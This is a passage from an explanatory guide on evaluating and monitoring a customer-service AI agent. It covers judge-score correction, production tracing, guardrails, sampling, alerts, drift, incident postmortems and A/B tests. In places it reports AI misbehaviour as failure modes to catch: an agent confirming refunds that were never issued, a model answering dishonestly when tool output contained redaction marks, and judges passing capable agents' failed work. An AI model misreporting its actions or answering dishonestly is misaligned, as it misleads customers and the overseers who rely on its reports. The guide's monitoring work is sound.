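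A likely reason is that the judges accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, where the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. These observational results don't show why the better agents' failures are harder to spot. Li ruled out one plausible explanation, that the agent's own closing message persuades the judges, because showing it to them had no measurable average effect on how many failed patches they accepted.

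On customer service tasks, one of Li's judges ranked the weaker agent first, although the other agent scored nine points higher on the benchmark. The judge had marked the better agent down for a procedural habit that the benchmark's database check doesn't cover. The shop could have the same problem if a new version of its agent starts asking customers to confirm their address twice and the judge lowers its score for that.

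Li recommends labelling both versions' runs on the same random tasks. The judge then adds very little precision because two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, leaving few differences for it to predict. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval by only 5%. If the two versions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.6 and the judge's errors on them are unrelated, the judge's benefit is only 40% of what it would be for a single version. For the shop, 100 labelled tasks with unlimited judged runs would then give the same precision as about 116 labelled tasks without the judge, compared with 141 when measuring one version.

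### Error rates that depend on the trace

A judge need not know which agent it is grading to treat two agents differently. Ameur and colleagues explain this with traces. If a judge finds long runs harder to grade, its average error rates depend on how many long runs an agent produces, even if it treats every individual run in the same way. Error rates measured on one agent's traces then don't apply to another's. The correction is wrong by

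[ θ × (change in q1) − (1 − θ) × (change in q0) ] / J,

where the changes are from the calibration set to the new agent and J is the value from the calibration set.

For example, the shop's old version and its new one, which double-checks its work, both succeeded in 80% of conversations. The judge's scores were 70% for the old version and 54% for the new one, whose runs are longer. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives 80% and 59%. This makes the old version's score accurate but widens the false gap between the versions from 16 to 21 points.

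Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents that corrected each agent's score using the grader's error rates on the other agents. The corrected scores ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high. Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents with known success rates. Even with a calibration set large enough to make the average error rates exact, the correction was off by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

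One remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of trace, but this takes many labels. With four lengths, four kinds of task and three levels of tool use, there are 48 combinations. After 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's traces fell into a combination with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. After 4,800 labels the share was 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Running the judge several times on each trace and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably help either, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of trace, the majority verdict will be wrong even more often.

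Having people label a random sample of each agent's own traces worked. In a simulation with the same 48 combinations, labelling a random 12% kept the average error at about 2 points. The estimator predicts the human label for every conversation from its trace and the judge's verdict. For each conversation that people have checked, it adds the prediction's error divided by the probability that the conversation would be checked. If every conversation has the same chance of being checked, this is a form of PPI.

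The chance of being checked can also differ between conversations, as long as the shop knows it. The shop might check 5% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, where the judge is less reliable. Each checked short conversation's error then counts 20 times and each long one's counts five times, so checking a larger share of long conversations doesn't distort the total. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge's predictions are poor, though its margin of error grows.

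These results come from simulations, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested their procedure with live judges. The argument for random checks doesn't depend on the simulations, because the shop controls who gets checked but not how a judge responds to a new agent.

### When to relabel, and when to withhold the corrected score

How much relabelling a change requires depends on what has changed:

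| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled traces and recalculate its error rates |
| The agent's model, prompt or tools | Label a random sample of the new version's conversations |
| The returns policy or the rubric | Relabel the affected traces, then run the judge on them again |
| The customers or their requests | Label a random sample of current conversations |

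The judge can also change without the shop's knowledge if its supplier updates the model. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors, and having the judge grade them again at regular intervals. Since the outputs never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests that switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

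The method uses a statistical test designed for repeated checking. Running an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Stable anchor scores don't show that the judge's error rates still hold for a new version of the agent, because the anchors contain none of that version's output.

The shop should label at least 30 random conversations for each version it measures, according to Arawjo, whose software does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. These minimums are for PPI. Thirty random conversations would contain about three failures, far too few to estimate q0 for Rogan-Gladen. Engineers also must not use these labels to develop the judge. If they adjust the prompt to fix the judge's disagreements with the labels, the judge will agree with humans more often on the labelled conversations than on the rest,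 and the correction will be too small.

Sometimes the shop should not report a corrected score at all. One warning sign is an impossible result, such as the 104% success rate the formula gives if the judge suddenly passes 97% of conversations. Lee and colleagues cap such values at 100%, which is reasonable when the excess is within the margin of error. A larger excess means the error rates are out of date, and reporting "100%" would hide that.

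The shop also has reason to stop if the interval for J reaches zero, because the correction divides by J. Fiedler advises against trying several estimators and choosing the one with the most convenient answer. The shop can report the human labels on their own, with their wider margin, and give the judge's raw pass rate separately, labeled as such. If it publishes a corrected score, readers also need q1, q0 and J with their intervals, the number of labels and how the shop chose them, and the versions of the judge and its prompt.

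Labels may also be missing for one part of the traffic. Suppose the shop starts serving customers in Spanish, and Spanish conversations soon make up 20% of the total, but every labelled trace is in English. If 90% of the English conversations succeed, they contribute 72 percentage points to the overall success rate, and the Spanish ones could add anything from 0 to 20. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range in such cases, here 72% to 92%, until people have labelled a random sample of the missing part.

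## Monitoring the agent in production

The random labels that these corrections need come from live conversations, which the shop can sample only if it has recorded them. Monitoring covers that recording and everything the shop does with the records. Suppose the customer with the broken $64 lamp writes in today. Her run goes through six steps:

1. The harness records every model call and tool call.
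2. A filter removes personal details, and the shop stores the record.
3. Code checks every finished run, and a judge scores all or some of them.
4. Software raises an alert if a run breaks a rule or a score moves too far.
5. A reviewer reads a sample of runs.
6. Engineers turn representative failures into tasks for the test suite.

### What the harness records

Engineers call the recording code instrumentation. It usually stores a run as a set of spans, each of which is a timed record of one operation. The lamp conversation produces a span for the whole run and one for each model call and tool call. leehanchung lists the fields that each step needs at a minimum. For the refund step, they might look like this:

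| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Run 48213, step 5 |
| Versions | Model, harness, and a fingerprint of the prompt and settings |
| Tool call | Refund tool, order number, $64 |
| Result | Payment system's reply |
| Time and cost | 0.8 seconds, $0.003 |
| Permission | Refunds up to $100 |
| State change | Pointer to the new row in the payment database |
| Verdicts | Grader results and failure labels, added later |

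leehanchung's version stores the tool's arguments and result as hashes, short fingerprints that match whenever the text matches. Hashes are enough to detect an agent that sends the same request twelve times. A judge can't read an amount from a hash, though, so the shop has to keep the text somewhere as well. Recording the state change at every step, instead of only at the end, also shows which step caused a failure.

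OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing common names for these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the tokens used, the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. A request for "gpt-4", for example, might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". Comparing the two names can reveal that a supplier has switched models. These conventions have no fields for price or database changes, so the shop has to add those itself.

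The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists a version that renamed the field for the model's provider and a later one that added an event for evaluation results. A dashboard that searches for a field's old name may show zero instead of an error. After each upgrade, the shop can send a test conversation through the system and check that every field arrives.

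### Redaction and storage

A support agent's traces contain names, addresses and complaints. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* therefore advises against capturing instructions, messages or model outputs unless the developer opts in. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With these defaults, the shop would know how long the refund took but not what the agent told the customer.

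Developers who want the text can put it in the spans or store it separately and put a reference in the spans. OpenTelemetry considers the first option suitable mainly for testing and recommends separate storage for production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data. With separate storage, the shop could let every engineer see response times and errors but let only reviewers read the conversations.

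If the shop isn't allowed to keep certain details, it has to remove them before storing the trace. *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes software that removes such details before the data leaves a company's network. According to hamel.dev, such tools miss some sensitive information, so someone has to check their output.

Redaction can also remove the evidence a grader needs. If the filter replaces every email address with "EMAIL", nobody can tell whether the address the customer gave matches the one on the order. Giving each distinct address its own numbered placeholder preserves the comparison. The filter should change only the stored copy, because the model that Sethi and colleagues tested often answered dishonestly when a tool's result contained a redaction mark.

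If privacy rules stop evaluators from reading any conversations, hamel.dev suggests first looking for customers who agree to share theirs, then working with experts who already have access. The third option is to use redacted traces. Synthetic traces are the last resort because evaluators can learn little from them about how real customers behave.

### Checks that can stop a refund

A guardrail is a check that runs before an action and can block it, such as the harness's $100 limit. Scoring happens after the action, so it can only show what went wrong. A grader may be accurate enough for scoring but too inaccurate to use as a guardrail.

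The shop's judge, for example, flags 60 of 100 failed conversations and 45 of 900 good ones. A reviewer spends a few minutes on each false alarm if the judge only scores finished runs, but a judge that blocks refunds could leave dozens of customers without money they are owed. Guardrails on refunds should therefore mostly be code. Before payment, code can check that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the order's price and that the order has not already been refunded. Doubtful cases can go to a member of staff.

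A guardrail also makes the customer wait, which favours code and small classifiers over large judges. The shop has to decide what happens when a check stops working. A refund should probably wait, but a reply should still go out if the tone classifier is offline. leehanchung recommends testing this in advance by shutting down tools or withdrawing permissions during a run.

The shop should log every attempt that a guardrail blocks. Otherwise, a new version of the agent that tries to issue twice as many invalid refunds will look no worse than the old one.

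Some problems are only visible after the agent has acted. Each night, code can compare the agent's refund confirmations with the payment database to find refunds that were confirmed but never issued. The false messages have already been sent, but staff can issue the missing refunds the next morning, before most customers notice.

### What the signals can and can't show

Payment records cover only refunds. For the rest of its traffic, the shop has to combine weaker signals:

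| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and response time | Broken tools and overloaded servers | A false refund message can be fast and cause no error |
| Ratings | Strong reactions | Few customers give them |
| Complaints | Failures that customers notice | They arrive late, and some customers give up quietly |
| Rephrased or repeated requests | Misunderstandings | Some are ordinary follow-up questions |
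| Abandoned conversations | Frustration | Satisfied customers also leave without a word |
| Handovers to staff | Requests the agent can't handle | Many handovers are correct |
| Judge scores | Failures covered by the rubric | The judge makes mistakes of its own |

Users rarely give explicit ratings. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 dislikes, or 0.16%. The same sessions contained 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down. Both figures can be right, because the second counts users, who may each have many sessions. The same paper cites earlier work in which asking for ratings too often made users less satisfied.

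Customers who give ratings are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations fail. If 5% of the affected customers click thumbs down and 1% of the others click thumbs up, the shop receives 50 negative ratings and 90 positive ones. The negative share is 36%, although the failure rate is 10%. If failures rise to 12%, the share goes up to 41%, but with so few ratings its standard error is 4 percentage points, so the shop could easily miss the change. A customer who believes a false refund message may also click thumbs up, because they rate the conversation before finding out that the refund hasn't arrived.

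Implicit signals are more plentiful but harder to interpret. *UXBench* found about one repeated request for every four sessions, and some of those users were probably asking about something else in similar words. A missing signal is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but has no reason to copy it. Some answers are more likely to draw a reaction, whatever their quality. If the shop's new version ends every reply with a question, customers will write back more often, and that alone could change the count of rephrased requests.

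Researchers disagree about how useful user feedback is for improving a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback from two collections of chatbot conversations. Using the content of the feedback, as well as whether the user was pleased, improved the model's performance on the short questions in MT-Bench but not on a benchmark with longer, more complex questions.

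Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that part of the problem is how researchers measure improvement. They had models revise answers with and without user feedback, including in synthetic cases where the correct fix was known. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, but model judges often preferred the worse revisions. If the shop's judge and its customers disagree, it would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the customers' feedback as noise without reading the conversations.

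Using handovers as a target requires particular care because an agent that rejects a valid $140 claim has fewer handovers than one that correctly passes the claim to staff. The shop can look at handovers together with the number of customers who contact it again about the same order within a week.

### Choosing which runs to read

Random sampling gives every run the same chance of review, so it can easily miss rare failures. If the agent refunds the wrong customer in 1 of 1,000 runs, a random sample of 500 contains at least one such run with probability

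1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39, or 39%.

The shop would need to read about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it reads 500 and finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 in 1,000.

Risk-based sampling gives suspicious runs a higher chance of review. Suppose a rule that compares the name on the order with the name in the conversation flags 2% of runs, including eight of every ten wrong-customer refunds. Reading 100 flagged runs would then turn up about four of these refunds. The rule misses the other two in ten, and it finds only the kind of problem its author anticipated. Other methods also have limits. According to hamel.dev, very long or slow runs may be perfectly good, and grouping runs by similarity depends on which features the software compares.

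Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups and draws randomly from each. In this example, the shop assigns each conversation to one group and reviews 100 from each:

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund or complaint | 8,000 | 100 | 6 | 480 |
| Refund, no complaint | 1,800 | 100 | 20 | 360 |
| Complaint | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
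| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 106 | 1,000 |

Reviewers found failures in 106 of 300 conversations, or 35%, but that figure overstates the problem because complaints make up a third of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. To recover the overall rate, the shop multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of traffic:

0.80 × 6% + 0.18 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 10%.

The shop must know how likely each conversation was to be selected for review, as it must for the random checks that correct a judge's scores. It should store that probability with the trace.

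Oversampling complaints widens the margin of error on the 10% failure rate to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a simple random sample of 300. But it provides 106 failures to learn from, whereas the random sample would contain only about 30.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should supply the operation, provider, requested model and server address at the start of an agent span, because these fields can guide sampling (the choice of which traces to keep). None of them shows whether the run will fail, so a system that discards most traces at the start will lose the records of most failures. The shop should therefore keep each record at least until the run ends and the first checks have finished.

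Between larger review rounds, a team can follow hamel.dev's suggestion of reading 10 to 20 unusual traces a week, such as very long conversations or ones with several retries. An incident or a jump in complaints calls for a full review round immediately.

### Alerts

Some events justify an alert even if they happen only once, such as a refund confirmation with no matching payment. Others matter only when they become more common, so the shop has to set a threshold for them.

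Suppose the judge scores every conversation, about 1,400 a day, and normally flags 10.5% of them. The daily share then has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points from chance alone. With a threshold two standard errors above normal, the alert goes off on about 2% of days when nothing has changed. If the shop tracks 20 unrelated measures this way, it gets a false alarm roughly every two days, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces this to about one false alarm a month.

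The stricter threshold misses more real increases in failures. It is 2.5 points above normal, and because the judge's J is 0.55, the true failure rate would have to rise from 10% to about 14.5% for the alert to go off on half of the days. The shop can detect smaller changes by comparing whole weeks, but it will find out about them later.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small part of the traffic. OpenAI's models, for example, began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that no evaluation had flagged the change. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included in the investigation.

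The cause became clearer a few months later, when OpenAI divided its traffic by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. A training reward for that personality had favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit had spread to the model's other responses. The shop might usefully divide its traffic by language, type of request, tool and agent version.

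An alert is only useful if a particular person has to respond to it. That person reads some of the affected traces and decides whether to restore the previous version, repair a tool or correct the judge. leehanchung recommends attaching the state changes to any failures added to the regression suite.

### Drift in the agent, its users and its judge

Live scores can fall even if nobody at the shop has changed the agent. Customers may start asking harder questions before Christmas, a courier may change the format of its tracking data, or the supplier may update the model. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, those notes can also change its behaviour. leehanchung describes how one wrong note can affect many later runs, and suggests repeating the same task with the memory switched off.

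*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes drift in the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The average user could therefore get worse results even if no new fault appeared in the software.

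The judge may also have changed. To find out, the shop needs a fixed set of old traces for the judge to grade again, like the anchors described in the section on correcting scores. The shop should first have the judge grade the set twice on an ordinary day to learn how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose the judge's pass rate on live traffic then falls from 89.5% to 85%, and the set has 400 traces, of which the judge originally passed 358. If it now passes only 340, its pass rate has fallen by the same 4.5 points on conversations that can't have changed, so the judge probably explains the drop. If it still passes about 358, the shop has to look for another cause.

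The second test is to run the current agent on a fixed set of tasks and grade the results with code where possible. Together, the two tests narrow down the cause:

| Judge on old traces | Agent on fixed tasks | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall | Results stay the same | The judge changed |
| Scores stay the same | Results fall | The agent, its model or a tool got worse |
| Scores stay the same | Results stay the same | Customers or their requests changed, or the fault occurs only in production |
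| Scores fall | Results fall | Both changed |

If the judge accounts for only part of the drop, subtracting the change in its scores on the old traces gives a rough estimate of the rest. This works only if the old traces resemble current traffic.

### Anthropic's August 2025 failures

The third row of the table includes faults in the servers that run the model, which a company's tests may never cover. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped for weeks. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud services, so a fault can affect only some users.

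| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Wrong choice of words by Haiku 3.5, and possibly by Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

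The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers. The fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users repeatedly got bad results while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

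The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared on one kind of chip, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

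Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The first fault was hard to detect when it misrouted 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average success rate would have dropped by only 0.8 points, less than the 0.9-point standard error of a suite of 1,000 independent tasks with a 90% pass rate. When the fault misrouted 16% of requests, it should have been much easier to see, provided the tests went through the affected servers.

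Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

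Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, and replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. The shop can copy the production check on a small scale by using a test account to send a few fixed conversations through its live system every day.

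### Later incidents in coding agents

Other published incidents also began with user reports. This partly reflects which incidents become public, because a company has less reason to explain a fault that its monitoring caught before customers noticed.

In the Codex investigation of October 2025, neither OpenAI's own use of the agent nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team made each piece of feedback traceable to a conversation and the exact hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also checked whether users' hourly return rate varied with features such as the model, software version and hardware. This analysis and separate tests showed that the agent performed slightly worse on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo found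 no single large fault that explained the complaints.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in its products' harness and settings:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users preferred the better answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
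- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

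Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the reasoning bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The delay had consequences outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

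The servers were working correctly this time, so these faults don't necessarily mean that the improvements promised in 2025 had failed. Tests that send prompts straight to the model would have missed all three changes. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers get, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It will also test the effect of removing individual lines from those instructions, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

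## Controlled experiments on live users

Through monitoring, the shop can see that its success rate has changed, but not whether a new version of the agent caused the change. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of conversations in November, the shop releases a new version on 1 December, and the December figure is 88%. If customers ask harder questions before Christmas, the old version might have managed only 86% in December, which would make the new version an improvement. A before-and-after comparison can't show this, because the version and the season changed together.

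In an A/B test, both versions of the agent run at the same time, and each customer is randomly assigned to one of them. The two groups then have about the same mix of hard questions, late deliveries and frustrated customers, and are similar in unrecorded ways too. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the version.

Random assignment makes the groups of customers comparable, but it doesn't remove bias in the grader. A grader that marks down long runs will still mark down a version that takes extra steps to double-check its work. Anthropic lists other limits of A/B tests: they take days or weeks, cover only changes that a company is willing to deploy, and give little insight into why a metric moved unless someone reads the transcripts.

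### Shadow runs and staged rollout

The shop can test the new version in a shadow deployment before any customer sees it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) defines a shadow deployment as one that logs a candidate's outputs on live traffic without serving them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk medical uses, where staff can check the outputs for accuracy before anyone acts on them.

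Shadow runs work better for document classifiers than for conversational agents. The customer replies to the old version's messages, so after the first turn the new version receives replies to messages it didn't send. It also can't issue a refund, so it doesn't get the payment system's response. The shop can still give the new version the real conversation up to some point and compare its proposed next step with the one the old version took.

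The next stage is a canary release, which sends a small share of real traffic to the new version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers this sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. For an agent that changes records, it suggests shadow runs or human approval of each action. The shop could have staff approve the new version's first few hundred refunds. The paper also asks for a stop condition written in advance and a named authority who can stop the release. It says the new version must not change during the canary, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests.

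At 1% of traffic, the new version would handle about 100 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations. If it falsely confirms refunds in 5% of them, the shop will almost certainly see a case within a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that week. The first stage limits the damage from a serious fault but can't establish that the new version is better.

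Raising the new version's share of traffic in steps can bias the comparison if the shop pools the results. Suppose both versions succeed in 90% of conversations in a quiet week and 80% in a busy one, and the new version gets 10% of traffic in the quiet week and 50% in the busy week. If the two weeks have equal traffic and the shop adds them together, the new version scores 81.7% and the old one 86.4%, although they are equally good. To avoid this, the shop has to compare the versions within each week and then average the differences. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that such shifts in traffic are a particular problem when a company retrains a model because its data has changed, since the data keeps changing during the comparison.

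### Assignment by customer

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version. If conversations were assigned separately, a customer whose refund went wrong under the old version might complain to the new one, and the unhappy conversation would count against the new version. The customer might also notice that the agent behaves differently from one day to the next. A common method is to use the customer's account number and the experiment's name to compute a number from 0 to 99, and give the new version to customers whose number is below 50. Each customer then gets the same version throughout the experiment, and a different experiment splits the customers differently.

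Microsoft's GitHub Copilot team runs controlled experiments on a model that suggests a programmer's next edit (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). The model isn't an agent, because it doesn't act by itself, but testing it on live users raises the same problems. For each experiment, the team draws a new random sample of users and splits it into equal groups. Most experiments last at least seven days, which evens out differences between weekdays and weekends.

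The team also checks that each group has its intended share of users. A mismatch usually means that something is removing users from one group. If the shop splits 10,000 customers equally and finds 5,200 in one group and 4,800 in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing before it logs some conversations, which would leave those failures out of the results.

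Several conversations with the same customer are not independent evidence. If every customer had two conversations and the results of each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the shop would need 30% more conversations for the same precision than if they were independent. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem for most metrics by calculating one figure per user and comparing the averages.

### Main and guardrail metrics

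Before the test starts, the shop should choose one main metric that the change is supposed to improve, such as the share of customers who get what they were owed and don't write again about the same order within a week. It also needs guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as false refund confirmations, refunds that break the policy, response time and handovers to staff.

One Copilot experiment shows why both kinds are necessary. Replacing two older models with a new one cut the average time before a suggestion appeared by 10.8%, but users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. A team that looked only at speed would have released the new model. Gong and colleagues instead changed how the editor displayed suggestions, and in the next experiment the model kept its speed without a significant loss on the other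 metrics.

A test can find no significant loss even when there is a real one. With 1,000 conversations per version and success near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a loss of two points. The shop should decide in advance how large a loss it could accept on each guardrail, and keep the test running until the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

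Testing more metrics also raises the chance of a false positive. If a change has no effect, the chance that at least one of 12 independent metrics passes the usual 5% significance test is 46%. The Copilot team reports 12 metrics. In its final experiment, dismissals fell by 10.1% (p = 0.045), but this result is not significant at the threshold of 0.004 that corrects for 12 metrics. The gains in speed are still significant after the correction.

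Metrics can also miss a fault. During internal testing, the Copilot team noticed that its model often put new code a line or two away from where it belonged. Neither the offline benchmarks nor the live experiments had detected this.

### How many conversations a test needs

A common approximation for the number of conversations in each arm (each version's group) is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected success rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

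To detect a two-point change near 90% success, the shop needs 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² = 3,600 independent conversations per arm. This assumes that it can measure success without error, for example from the payment database. If it relies instead on the judge from the opening table, whose J is 0.55, a two-point change in real failures changes the share of flagged conversations by 1.1 points. That share is about 10.5%, so the shop needs 16 × 0.105 × 0.895 / 0.011², or about 12,400 conversations per arm.

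| Real change, in points | Change the judge shows | Per arm, from records | Per arm, from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.75 | 580 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3,600 | 12,400 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 14,400 | 49,700 |

With 10,000 conversations a week split equally, the two-point test would take about five days using records and two and a half weeks using the judge. A one-point test with the judge would take ten weeks, and by then the shop would probably have a newer version to test. For many small companies, live experiments are practical only for large changes, and offline tests are the better choice for the rest.

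Large companies look for much smaller effects. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used model-written explanations for its recommendations. Its model judges agreed well with people and found few defects, which showed that the explanations met the company's standard but not that they helped members. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the explanations led to 0.3% more sessions in which someone found something to play and 0.2% more viewing of unfamiliar titles. The shop could never detect effects that small, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many conversations.

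### Early looks and lucky winners

The sample-size formula assumes that the shop analyses the results once, at the end. If it runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference between two identical versions about 19% of the time, because each analysis can produce a false alarm. One solution is to use a stricter threshold. With ten analyses, requiring a p-value below about 0.011 each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but a test that runs to the end then needs over a quarter more conversations.

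If the new version starts causing harm, such as refunding the wrong customers, the shop should switch it off without waiting for a significance test. Stopping early for harm may occasionally discard a good version after a run of bad luck, but it can't make a bad version look good. The Copilot team stopped four of its 24 candidates early, mostly after clear regressions.

Testing many versions creates a similar problem, even if nobody checks the results early. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the measurement error for each is one point. The best result will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for their released models come from the same experiments they used to choose those models, so the real gains may be smaller. The shop can get a fairer estimate by retesting the winner on new customers.

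### Interference between the two groups

A/B tests assume that one customer's version doesn't affect another customer's result. Shared staff can break this assumption. Suppose a shop's agent has 1,400 conversations a day and its staff can take 100 handovers a day. The old version hands over 6% of conversations to staff, or 84 a day, and the new one hands over 8%. In an equal split, the total is 98, so nobody waits long and the new version looks fine. After a full release, the total rises to 112 and the queue grows every day.

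If the queue forms during the test, customers of both versions wait in it, so satisfaction falls for both and the comparison doesn't show the harm. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes the same problem at Netflix, which tested whether limiting video quality would relieve busy networks. Both groups' data travelled over the same links, so a test on a small share of traffic did not predict the effect of limiting everyone's video quality.

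More participants can make such a test less informative. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) modelled trials in which patients who stop taking their medicine become eligible for a call from a support worker. With a fixed number of workers, adding patients at first makes the trial more likely to detect the treatment's effect. Beyond a certain point, patients wait so long for a call that the treatment becomes weaker, and the trial is more likely to miss its effect. The shop should therefore report staff waiting times with every result that involves handovers.

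Shared memory also causes interference. If the agent keeps notes on which couriers lose parcels, and both versions read the same notes, a new version that writes better notes will also help the old one. The measured difference then understates the improvement. Giving each version its own memory prevents this. To avoid interference through shared staff, the shop can reserve part of the team for each group, or switch all customers between versions in randomly chosen blocks of time. Switching requires a longer test, because each block counts as roughly one observation, however many conversations it contains.

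### Nubank's live tests

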